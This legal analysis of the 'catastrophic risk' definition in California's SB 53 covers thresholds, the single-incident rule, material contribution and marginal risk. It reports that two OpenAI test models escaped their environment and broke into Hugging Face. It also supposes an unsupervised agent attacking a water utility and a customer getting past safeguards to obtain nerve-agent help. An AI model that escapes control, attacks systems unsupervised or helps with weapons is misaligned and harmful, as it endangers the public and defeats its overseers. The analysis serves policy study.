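# Catastrophic risk under California's SB 53: what the definition covers and what developers must assess

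## The act, the developers it covers and the text of the definition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a safety law for the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Companies that build such models must publish basic information about them and report certain incidents to the state. The largest of these companies must also publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) lists it among the state laws that took effect on 1 January 2026. The act does not oblige developers to assess a hazard that falls outside its definition of catastrophic risk, however serious the hazard.

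SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at such a law. The legislature passed the San Francisco senator's first bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, that bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down completely and pay for annual outside audits, with penalties of up to 30% of a model's computing cost for repeat violations. Governor Newsom vetoed it and convened an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The following month, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was rebuilding SB 53 around the group's recommendations.

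Legislators then scaled back the bill before the final votes. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the act covers. They also merged a separate term, "dangerous capabilities", into the definition of "catastrophic risk" and added several exclusions. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate agreed by 29 to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records.

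### Which models and which developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added section 22757.11 to the Business and Professions Code. The section defines the act's coverage in stages, starting with the foundation model, which is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The language model underlying a chatbot meets this definition, but a system that only reads chest X-rays does not, however much it cost to build.

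A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips running continuously at 10^15 operations a second each would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

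A frontier developer is a person, in practice a company, that has trained a frontier model or has started to. The company must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. This seems to exclude a small firm that downloads somebody else's very large model and adjusts it with little computing power. Because the definition includes the words "intends to use", a company can become a frontier developer while its first big training run is still under way.

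A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it, so a small developer counts as large if its parent's revenues exceed the threshold. Only large frontier developers must have a plan for managing catastrophic risk and publish summaries of their risk assessments, though the definition of catastrophic risk refers to any frontier developer.

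A developer "deploys" a frontier model when it lets a third party use the model, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count, and neither does use by only the developer's own staff. In-house use can still create a catastrophic risk, because the definition of that risk covers more than deployment.

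### The definition as five questions

Subdivision (c) of the same section defines catastrophic risk in one long sentence, followed by three exclusions. Applying the definition means answering five questions, which follow the order of the text.

1. Is the risk "foreseeable and material"? A harm that nobody could have anticipated fails here, and so does one too remote or slight to matter. The act defines neither word.

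2. Would the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model "materially contribute" to the harm? The four nouns span a model's life, from training it, through keeping its files on a server that a thief might reach, to running it in-house or selling access. The act leaves "materially contribute" undefined as well.

3. Is the harm large enough? More than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or else the damage to or loss of property must exceed $1 billion.

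4. Would the harm arise from a single incident that involves a frontier model doing one of three listed things? The first is giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

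5. Does an exclusion apply? The act leaves out risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, so long as the other source is not itself a foundation model. It leaves out risks from lawful activity of the federal government. And it leaves out harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute, which largely repeats the second question from the other side.

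A risk is catastrophic only if the answers to the first four questions are all yes and the answer to the fifth is no. The list of conduct follows the concerns in the Legislature's findings at the start of the act, which refer to AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and to "both malicious uses and malfunctions". Because the definition covers risks, a developer can face one, and owe duties because of it, years before anybody is hurt or even if nobody ever is.

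To see the order of the legal test, suppose a company has trained a frontier model and is about to sell it as an agent that operates computers by itself. In the company's own tests, the agent broke into a replica of a water utility's control system and changed the chemical dosing. Staff worry that a customer could direct the agent to attack a real utility and leave it unsupervised, and that the water would seriously injure 80 people, putting them in hospital but killing none.

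This risk meets the definition of a catastrophic risk. It is foreseeable because the company has watched the agent behave this way, and we can assume it is likely enough to be material. Deployment would put the agent in the customer's hands, and the agent itself would do the breaking in, so the contribution is about as direct as it could be. The eighty serious injuries exceed the threshold of 50, and they result from a single incident involving a cyberattack that no human supervises. None of the exclusions applies: the injuries come from the agent's actions rather than from information it outputs, no federal agency is involved, and the model's contribution is material even though the utility's own software also contributes to the harm.

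Small changes to the facts would change the result. If the worst foreseeable outcome were 30 injuries and $200 million in repairs, the inquiry would stop at the third question, even if the agent behaved the same way. If a skilled hacker approved each step, the same 80 people would fall ill, but the attack would have had human supervision, so the risk would probably fail at the fourth question unless the agent was also evading someone's control.

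### Two common misreadings

Several published summaries get the definition's structure wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum presents it as four items joined by "or": a casualty and damage figure, help with weapons, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, and evasion of control. *SB 53*, an explainer from Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, does the same. A reader of either would wrongly conclude that any one of the four is enough to meet the definition.

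The statute requires both the harm threshold and the listed conduct, because it counts only deaths, injuries or damage "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things. If either were enough, the water-utility agent would pose a catastrophic risk even if it could injure only 30 people, and so would a model likely to escape a test environment and then do nothing.

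In July 2026, two OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident triggered none of California's disclosure rules, according to Politico reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Developers must report harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises, so OpenAI could have had to report the incident if evading control were a catastrophic risk by itself.

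Both summaries also give the casualty threshold as "50 or more" people, where the act requires more than 50, and both omit "materially" before "contribute". The wrong threshold affects only an incident with exactly 50 victims. Omitting "materially" is more serious because the word limits which contributions to the harm count.

The other common error is to mention only deaths. The synopsis of the Assembly committee's analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", although the clause-by-clause summary on the following pages reproduces the definition correctly. The act counts serious injuries the same as deaths, so a risk can qualify even if no one would die. The omission matters most for harms that disable far more people than they kill, such as some chemical releases. A developer that screened only for mass deaths would miss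 the harm to the 80 hospital patients in the example.

### The text at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, there were no known amendments to the definition, court decisions interpreting it or state guidance explaining it.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked for changes to SB 53 in August 2026, in the last days of the legislative session. According to The Next Web, the company wanted the act to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. The definition of catastrophic risk already includes "development", so the proposal concerned what developers must monitor and report more than what the term means. LegiScan's history of SB 53 lists nothing after the Governor signed the bill and it was filed as Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025, but that history would not show amendments made by a later bill.

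In September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. They regulate who may audit AI systems and, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, do not require developers to undergo an audit. Later that month he issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which credits SB 53 with setting "baseline requirements" for safe AI. The order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to California law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that one idea on their list was to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover losses of control like the Hugging Face attack. That term refers to events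 that developers must report, and widening it would not change the definition of catastrophic risk.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to AGORA's online copy of the act, *California SB 53* (2025). This requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". The Legislature can rewrite that definition at any time, but nobody has a standing duty to propose changes to it.

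A First Amendment challenge to another California law, AB 2013, could also affect SB 53. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, argues that this unconstitutionally compels speech. A trial court refused to suspend the law, and the company appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports lawyers' concern that a broad ruling on appeal could endanger SB 53's disclosure duties too. Such a ruling could make the definition of catastrophic risk less important by striking down duties that depend on it, without clarifying what the definition means.

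Official guidance is just as thin. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, runs a reporting portal. The portal's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, quotes one of the reporting duties and refers readers to the bill for the rest. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November (Ziosi et al., 2026), still described California as having to choose which companies such a law should cover, how detailed their risk plans should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. It describes an approach in which companies are trusted to design their own risk management and government bodies verify the results. For now, each developer is the first to interpret "catastrophic risk" in its own case, with little guidance beyond the statute's wording.

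## How much harm counts, and why it must come from a single incident

Harm meets the threshold if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or if property damage or loss exceeds $1 billion. The two tests cannot be combined, so an attack that seriously injures 45 people and destroys $900 million of equipment falls below the threshold. Neither test has a geographical limit, so victims outside California count the same as victims inside it.

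The threshold concerns the size of a possible outcome, not the average harm that a developer expects. Suppose a company thinks its model has a 2% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 20, but the possible death toll is far above 50, so the risk meets this part of the definition. Whether a 2% chance is "material" is a separate matter. If a model were certain to injure 40 people but could never injure more, the risk would not meet the threshold.

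### Deaths and serious injuries

The act does not define "serious injury", but other California laws define similar terms. Section 12022.7 of the Penal Code defines "great bodily injury", which can lengthen a prison sentence, as a significant or substantial physical injury. Section 243 of the same code defines "serious bodily injury" as a serious impairment of physical condition, such as loss of consciousness, concussion, a broken bone or serious disfigurement. Under workplace safety law, in section 6302 of the Labor Code, an injury is serious if it requires a hospital stay for more than observation or diagnostic tests, or if it involves an amputation, the loss of an eye or serious permanent disfigurement.

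None of these definitions governs SB 53, but a court would probably look at them, and they can lead to different results. If a chemical release put 60 people in hospital for three days of treatment and all of them recovered fully, all 60 would have serious injuries under the workplace test. Under the Penal Code, the answer would depend on the medical details of each case. The reverse can happen with 60 mild concussions, because section 243 lists concussion as an example of serious bodily injury, but most of the victims might go home the same day and so not meet the workplace test.

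It is also unclear whether the injury must be physical. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, used the criminal-law term "great bodily injury". In AGORA's copy of the act, SB 53 uses "bodily injury" in its list of critical safety incidents and "serious physical injury" in its rule on urgent reports, but its definition of catastrophic risk includes neither "bodily" nor "physical". One can therefore argue that severe psychiatric harm counts. The act also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which supports that argument.

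"Serious injury" seems more naturally read as physical injury, because the phrase comes right after "death" and the act's findings mention biological attacks and hacking but no psychological harm. The choice of reading would matter in a case such as mass extortion with stolen therapy records, where victims might suffer badly without any physical wound. Infection with a dangerous pathogen should count on either reading, since a definition that lists biological weapons would make little sense if disease were not an injury.

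It is also unclear whether deaths and injuries are added together. Suppose an attack kills 30 people and seriously injures 25 others. If the act counts deaths and serious injuries toward a single threshold of more than 50 people, the attack meets it with a total of 55. If the act instead requires either more than 50 deaths or more than 50 serious injuries, the attack meets neither threshold.

The first reading, which counts deaths and serious injuries together, is better. The act sets one number for both, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed deaths and injuries as a single item in its September 2025 summary of the threshold. Counting them separately would produce strange results, because 51 serious injuries with no deaths would meet the threshold but 50 deaths plus 50 serious injuries would not. Somebody who dies in an attack has also normally suffered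 a serious injury first, so even a separate count of serious injuries should come to 55. A developer that relied on the narrower reading to leave such a risk out of its assessments would be in a weak legal position.

### What counts as property

Section 22757.11(l) defines property as "tangible or intangible property". The definition is circular, but it covers losses that aren't physical. Section 22757.16 excludes "the loss of value of equity", meaning a fall in the value of shares or other ownership stakes in a company. The whistleblower chapter in the Labor Code repeats the $1 billion figure and the equity rule but not the definition of property.

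Stolen cryptocurrency is a clear case, because it is an intangible asset with a market price and the owner no longer has it. The loss may still be hard to value, because the act does not specify the date on which to measure it. Coins worth $1.1 billion when a thief takes them might be worth $900 million a week later. The value at the time of the theft seems the sensible measure. The act also does not specify whether a later recovery of the coins reduces the loss.

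Destroyed data will usually qualify as damaged property too, at least if it is software, business records or trade secrets that a company owns. The dollar amount is much easier to dispute. If the company has good backups, the damage may be no more than the cost of restoring the data. Without backups, the figure could be the cost of recreating the data, the price a buyer would have paid for it or the income it would have produced, and these could differ by hundreds of millions of dollars.

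Copying is even harder to classify as damage or loss. If a thief copies a drug company's research, the company still has its data, but the research is no longer secret. A court could treat that as damage to a trade secret, which is a form of intangible property, but the developer could reasonably argue that nothing was damaged or lost.

Revenue lost during an outage is the most disputable of the common cases. A retailer owns its servers, its stock and the money in its accounts, but not the sales it hoped to make on a day when its website was down. On the ordinary meaning of the words, those missing sales are not "damage to, or loss of, property". The counterargument is that intangible property includes contracts and other legal rights to payment, and that the act calls for a liberal interpretation. This has some force where an outage destroys income already due under a signed contract, but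 it is weak for sales that might never have happened.

A fall in share price plainly does not count toward the $1 billion threshold. If it did, the threshold would be easy to reach, since a company worth $200 billion loses $1 billion in market value when its shares drop by half a percent, which can happen on an ordinary day. The exclusion covers only the loss of value, however. If an AI agent emptied brokerage accounts of shares worth $1.2 billion, that should count, because the owners would have lost the shares themselves.

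It is less clear whether a fall in the price of other assets counts. Suppose a cyberattack shakes confidence in a digital currency, and its holders lose $3 billion even though no coins are stolen. Section 22757.16 mentions only equity. Other falls in value may count if the section is an exception to a broad rule, but not if it merely confirms that a change in price was never damage to property. The committee's September analysis supports both readings, because it lists the equity rule among the bill's new "exemptions" on one page and states that the amendment "clarifies" the point on another.

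### Three real losses for scale

Some recent events show how large $1 billion is, though nobody has attributed any of them to a frontier model.

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, in an operation that the FBI attributed to North Korea. The loss was about 50% above the act's threshold, and nearly all of it was property on any reading. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time, so for theft, the threshold is close to the largest loss that had ever occurred.

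It is less clear whether a ransomware attack, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, would meet the threshold. In February 2024, one shut down Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims across the United States. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, put the cost for 2024 at about $3.1 billion, and its chief executive told Congress that the company had paid a $22 million ransom. The ransom is clearly lost property, but the rest of the cost came from responding to the attack and from disruption to the business, not all of which is obviously property damage. The total is about three times the threshold if all of it counts, but only a small fraction of the threshold if just the ransom does.

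The software outage of July 2024 raises the same difficulty, though no attacker was involved. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, grounding flights and interrupting hospitals and banks. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Most of the computers worked again once staff removed the faulty file, so the losses came largely from interrupted business. If only repair costs and lost assets count, the damage from an incident on that scale could fall below $1 billion. A developer whose model could cause widespread outages therefore has to decide how to treat lost revenue before it can decide whether the risk is large enough to count.

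### What makes an incident single

The more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses must come from a single incident. The definition's word order leaves a small doubt, because "arising from a single incident" follows the property threshold and a lawyer could argue that it limits only property losses. On that reading, the casualty threshold would have no connection to the listed conduct, and a model that contributed to 51 unrelated injuries over several years could pose a catastrophic risk. The committee's analysis gives the more sensible reading. It describes both thresholds and then explains that "such harm" must arise from a single incident.

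The act does not define "incident", but the harm only has to arise from the incident, so that harm can spread over time and distance. If somebody releases a pathogen once and 60 people die of it over two months in five countries, the release is still a single incident. One break-in at a software supplier could also be a single incident, even if it harmed thousands of the supplier's customers.

It is harder to decide whether linked attacks count as a single incident. Suppose an AI agent steals $600 million from one bank on Monday and $600 million from another on Thursday, using the same software flaw and working for the same criminal. The total is $1.2 billion, but each theft is well below the threshold. The developer would argue that these are two incidents, and could point out that the Legislature removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from an earlier version of the bill. The opposing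 argument is that the shared plan, flaw and operator make the thefts one incident in two stages. The developer seems to have the better case, mainly because of the deleted words. If the agent had stolen from both banks within an hour of a single instruction, the opposing argument would probably be stronger.

The distinction matters less when a developer is assessing risk in advance. An agent that can steal $600 million twice can probably also steal more than $1 billion at once, and that possibility is enough to meet this part of the definition. The single-incident rule matters most for models that cause small harms very often.

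If 200,000 copies of one model each stole $6,000, the total would be $1.2 billion. The whole campaign is arguably a single incident if one criminal launched all the copies together with the same instructions. But if thousands of unrelated criminals each used the model for their own frauds, there are thousands of incidents, and none comes near the threshold. The same reasoning excludes most diffuse harms, however large their total.

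### How the threshold changed during drafting

Senator Wiener called the text of SB 53 "a working draft" when he expanded the bill in July 2025, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). The threshold changed considerably over the next two months. The table compares its versions with those of SB 1047.

| Version | People | Money | One incident or several |
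|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no figure | At least $500 million in damage | For cyberattacks, one incident or several related ones |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no figure | At least $500 million in damage, adjusted for inflation | For cyberattacks, one attack or a series |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
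| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, excluding equity value | A single incident |

Halving the casualty figure widened the act's scope. An attack that seriously injured 80 people would have fallen below the July threshold but exceeds the present one. In its July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the high threshold would capture only the most dire situations. In its September analysis, the committee listed many ways legislators had narrowed the bill but did not mention that the lower casualty figure had broadened it.

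Deleting "scheme, or course of conduct" narrowed the definition. Under the July text, the two bank thefts would almost certainly have counted together, and so would the 200,000 small thefts if one criminal had organised them. Thefts by unrelated criminals would probably not have counted together even then, since the criminals share no scheme.

The effect of the new wording on property is less clear. The new phrase, "damage to, or loss of, property", describes physical destruction by a fire or an explosion more naturally than the old one, "damage to rights in money or property", which better suits theft and fraud. Dropping "money" makes it slightly harder to argue that lost revenue counts, but thefts of money are unaffected because stolen money is still property. The September analysis uses the new phrase in its summary of the bill and the old one in its commentary, which a lawyer could cite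 as a sign that the committee saw no difference between them.

SB 53's threshold is narrower than SB 1047's in most respects. An early version of SB 1047 introduced the $500 million figure, and the Senate Judiciary Committee described that version's cyberattack provision as counting only financial damage. By the hearing covered in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), legislators had added mass casualties as an alternative and allowed related cyberattacks to count together. SB 53 doubles the dollar figure and does not mention related attacks. It also requires damage to or loss of property, whereas SB 1047 required only "damage", which could more easily have included lost business. Finally, it drops SB 1047's category for other grave harms of comparable severity, which could have covered cases that did not meet the numerical thresholds.

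The change on casualties is harder to judge. SB 53 gives developers a number, but SB 1047 never put one on "mass casualties", so nobody can show whether the new threshold is higher or lower than the one a court would have chosen under the earlier bill.

SB 53 reaches further than SB 1047 in one respect. SB 1047's clause on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons required mass casualties, with no alternative threshold for financial damage. If a radiological device contaminated a port and caused $2 billion in damage without seriously hurting anyone, the incident would exceed SB 53's property threshold. It would not have met SB 1047's weapons clause, though it might have fitted that bill's final category.

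SB 1047 would also have raised its dollar figures each year in line with inflation. SB 53 fixes its threshold at $1 billion, so inflation will slowly lower it in real terms. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion in 2036 would buy what about $744 million buys in 2026.

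## Foreseeable risk and material contribution

Exceeding the harm threshold is not enough for a possible incident to meet the definition. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and the developer's handling of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. The first phrase requires the risk to be serious enough, and the second requires a strong enough link between the developer and the harm. The Legislature set numerical thresholds for casualties, property damage, computing power and revenue, but not for the seriousness of the risk or the strength of the link. Both phrases were already in the bill when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed it in July 2025, and legislators kept them when they rewrote the harm threshold.

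### Which risks are foreseeable

The act covers foreseeable risks, including those a developer did not foresee. California courts have used the word "foreseeable" in negligence cases for decades. In Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone (1983), a car struck a man in a roadside phone booth. The state Supreme Court treated a danger as foreseeable if it was likely enough that a reasonably thoughtful person would take account of it, even if it was not probable. Under that approach, a developer cannot make a risk unforeseeable by declining to test for it, especially if other companies have published worrying results for similar models.

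Negligence law also generally requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not its details. A developer that knows its agent can break into industrial control systems should foresee an attack on a water utility, even if nobody on its staff has thought of the particular utility or software flaw. A developer would have an even harder time arguing that the dangers the Legislature named in its findings were unforeseeable.

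The word "foreseeable" therefore excludes few risks when a developer assesses them in advance, since staff who have written a risk down have foreseen it. The word matters more after an incident. If a model caused a disaster in a way nobody could have anticipated, the developer could argue that no "catastrophic risk" had materialised, because the risk was never foreseeable.

### How large a risk must be to be material

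The two uses of "material" need separate answers because a model could contribute heavily to an attack that remains very unlikely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a chemical attack seriously injuring more than 50 people is 1 in 10,000 without a certain model and 3 in 10,000 once the model is on sale. If such an attack then happened, there would be a two-in-three chance that it would not have happened without the model, which is a large contribution. Yet the model adds only 2 in 10,000 to the yearly chance, or one extra attack every 5,000 years on average, and the developer could argue that a risk this small is not material.

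The risk of an attack can also be material when the model's contribution is not. Suppose criminals already have a 5% chance each year of causing more than $1 billion in property damage through cyberattacks, and a model that corrects the spelling in their emails raises the figure to 5.01%. A 5% chance of such damage is clearly material, but the model would account for only about one such attack in 500. This case fails the definition because the relevant risk is the chance that the developer's handling of the model will contribute materially to an attack, not the chance that an attack will happen. It would probably fail the listed-conduct requirement too.

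Securities law offers one way to decide when a small chance is material. In Basic v. Levinson (1988), a case about undisclosed merger talks, the US Supreme Court weighed the probability of a future event against its magnitude. The findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53 suggest a similar approach, because they call for due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A 2 in 10,000 chance of an attack that injures 60 people might then be immaterial, while the same chance of a pathogen release that kills 100,000 would be material, because it amounts to 20 expected deaths a year. A 2% chance of contributing to 1,000 deaths would be material on almost any weighing of probability and magnitude.

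This approach is sensible, but the text does not require it. A developer could argue that "material" must refer to probability alone, because the act already accounts for magnitude through the harm threshold. But that reading would treat a risk to 60 people the same as an equally likely risk to 60 million.

The definition also does not specify whether to measure the risk before or after safeguards. If a model could help someone make a nerve agent but filters block nearly all such requests, the remaining risk may be tiny. The rest of the act suggests first measuring the risk without safeguards. Large frontier developers must describe how they identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" and how they then apply mitigations. A company that counted its filters from the start could conclude that it had no catastrophic risk to mitigate, and so never examine whether the filters worked.

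### The nearest legal tests

In injury cases, California courts regularly decide whether someone's conduct contributed enough to a harm to count as a cause. The standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), defines a "substantial factor" as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause.

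The substantial factor test sets a lower bar than the word "substantial" suggests. In Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois (1997), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court excluded only forces that play an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" part. It also warned against overemphasizing "substantial", because defendants had used the word to escape responsibility for harm that would not have happened without them. In a later case, Bockrath v. Aldrich Chemical, the court added that even a very minor force is a substantial factor if it does cause harm. Developers could try to use "materially" in SB 53 to escape responsibility in the same way, and they would face the same objection.

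Under an optional sentence in the instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without that conduct (the "but for" test). The Judicial Council explains that judges leave this sentence out when two independent forces operate at the same time and either would have been enough to cause the harm, as when two fires meet and burn down a house. So if an attacker got complete instructions for a weapon from two models, neither developer could use the other's model as an excuse.

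SB 1047 used a different phrase. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines a critical harm as one "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, whose organisation supported the bill, tied those words to ordinary tort law. He wrote that if a criminal modified a safe model to make it dangerous, but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not have caused or materially enabled the harm. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often have applied the "but for" test.

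"Contribute" seems broader than "enable". Enabling an attack suggests making it possible, whereas a person can contribute to an attack that others could have carried out alone. If a team of trained chemists could make a nerve agent for an attack without help, and a model does a third of the technical work, the model has contributed to the attack but probably has not enabled it. British courts have long used almost the same words as SB 53. In Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw (1956), a case about a worker who inhaled harmful dust from two sources, the House of Lords held that any contribution was material unless it was negligible. That decision has no authority in California, but it shows that a contribution can be material without being major.

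### Why tort cases guide but do not bind

The Legislature chose words other than "substantial factor," which suggests that it did not intend to adopt the tort test. The tort test also serves a different purpose. Juries use it to decide who should pay for a harm that has already happened, whereas a developer applying SB 53 must decide what to assess and disclose about harms that may never happen.

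The standard of proof therefore differs. An injured person must show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a cause of the harm. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack from 2 to 3 in 10,000 and an attack followed, there would be only a one-in-three chance that the attack would not have happened without the model, and a victim with no other evidence would lose. SB 53 has no such rule and requires only a material risk that the developer will contribute to the harm. A closer parallel is the special instruction for asbestos cases, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025), which lets a claimant prove causation by showing that exposure was a substantial factor contributing to the risk of cancer.

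Tort law also examines the defendant's culpable conduct, such as carelessness or a defective product. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not require fault. A developer can take every reasonable precaution and still face a catastrophic risk, which it must assess if it is a large frontier developer.

The liberal-interpretation clause in Section 5 of the act favours the broader reading of both uses of "material" in a doubtful case, because the act's purposes include giving the public and the state more information about serious risks. For example, it would support treating a low-probability, high-casualty risk as material and a third of the technical work as a material contribution. But a court cannot use the clause to remove "materially" from the text. A developer facing a civil penalty could also point out that courts often interpret penalty provisions narrowly.

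The same section preserves duties and remedies under other laws. A court hearing a negligence claim after an AI-assisted attack would therefore apply the ordinary tort test, even if the developer had reasonably concluded that its contribution was not material under SB 53.

### Stolen, misused and modified models

The contribution must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's overview, describes a risk that a developer's "use" of a model "could cause" the harm. A reader could wrongly conclude from this wording that a poorly secured model poses no catastrophic risk until the developer runs it, or that a model must be the sole cause of an attack.

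Because the list includes development, the link between the developer and the harm is usually easy to establish. If the developer had never built the model, nobody could have used it in an attack. In most cases, the remaining uncertainty is how much the model itself contributed.

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) from the developer's servers, remove the model's safeguards, and use it to plan a biological attack. The developer never deployed the model, but it did develop and store it. In a negligence case, the victims would have to show that poor security led to the theft. Under SB 53, storing the model can contribute to the harm, however good the security was. Better security still helps the developer because it makes theft less likely and may reduce the risk enough that it is no longer material.

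The developer might argue that the thieves' crime broke the chain of causation. Tort law has such a defence, set out in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), but it requires the later misconduct to be a highly unusual or extraordinary response to the situation. Theft of a valuable model does not meet that test. The act requires large frontier developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, so legislators evidently expected attempts at theft.

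Misuse by a customer is a simpler case. Suppose a customer gets past the safeguards on a model that the developer sells online and obtains detailed help with making a nerve agent. The customer commits the crime, but the developer made the help available by deploying the model, and its computers generated that help. A developer can contribute to a harm even when someone else is guilty of causing it. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) applies the same principle to negligence. Terms of service that forbid weapons work would not remove the developer's contribution either, though effective monitoring of customers would lower the risk. If the customer used the model only to format a shopping list, the contribution would be too trivial to count.

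Open-weight models are a harder case. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and a stranger trains the model further on toxicology data until it can guide a chemical attack. Publishing the weights counts as deployment, and the stranger's changes are an expected result of it, but the dangerous ability came partly from training that the developer neither did nor controlled.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked legislators to exclude models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified, in a letter quoted in the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted text has no such exclusion, and no equivalent of SB 1047's "covered model derivative", a term that expressly included copies and some modified versions of a model.

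The developer could therefore argue that a heavily modified model is no longer the one it released. This argument is weak when the changes are small, because a lightly retrained copy still reflects more than 10^26 operations of the developer's training. It becomes stronger as the stranger's own training accounts for more of what the model can do. The developer could also argue that the stranger could have achieved the same thing with another company's open model. Whether that should matter depends on which comparison is used.

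### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to that already posed by existing tools. Governor Newsom's expert group made this idea central to its advice on risk. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the group recommended that policymakers consider whether foundation models present risks beyond those society already accepts from earlier technologies, such as search engines.

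The idea came from research on open models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for measuring marginal risk, and found that research at the time was not good enough to establish it for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps:

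1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Produce evidence of the added risk.
5. Consider how hard the added risk would be to defend against.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In the chemical attack example, the second step gives the original 1 in 10,000 and the fourth gives the added 2 in 10,000. The method does not determine whether the added amount is material.

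The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the expert group's advice, then introduced the definition of catastrophic risk with the words "To that end". It said that each kind of listed conduct would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. For example, a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine the information and guide the person through making one.

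The enacted text only partly reflects the advice. It does not include "marginal" or any equivalent. An early version of SB 1047 did have an explicit test, which, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, covered capabilities that could enable harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without access to a covered model. SB 53's main clause makes no such comparison, so the principle has to apply through the phrase "materially contribute", the requirement of expert-level help with weapons, and the exclusion for publicly accessible information.

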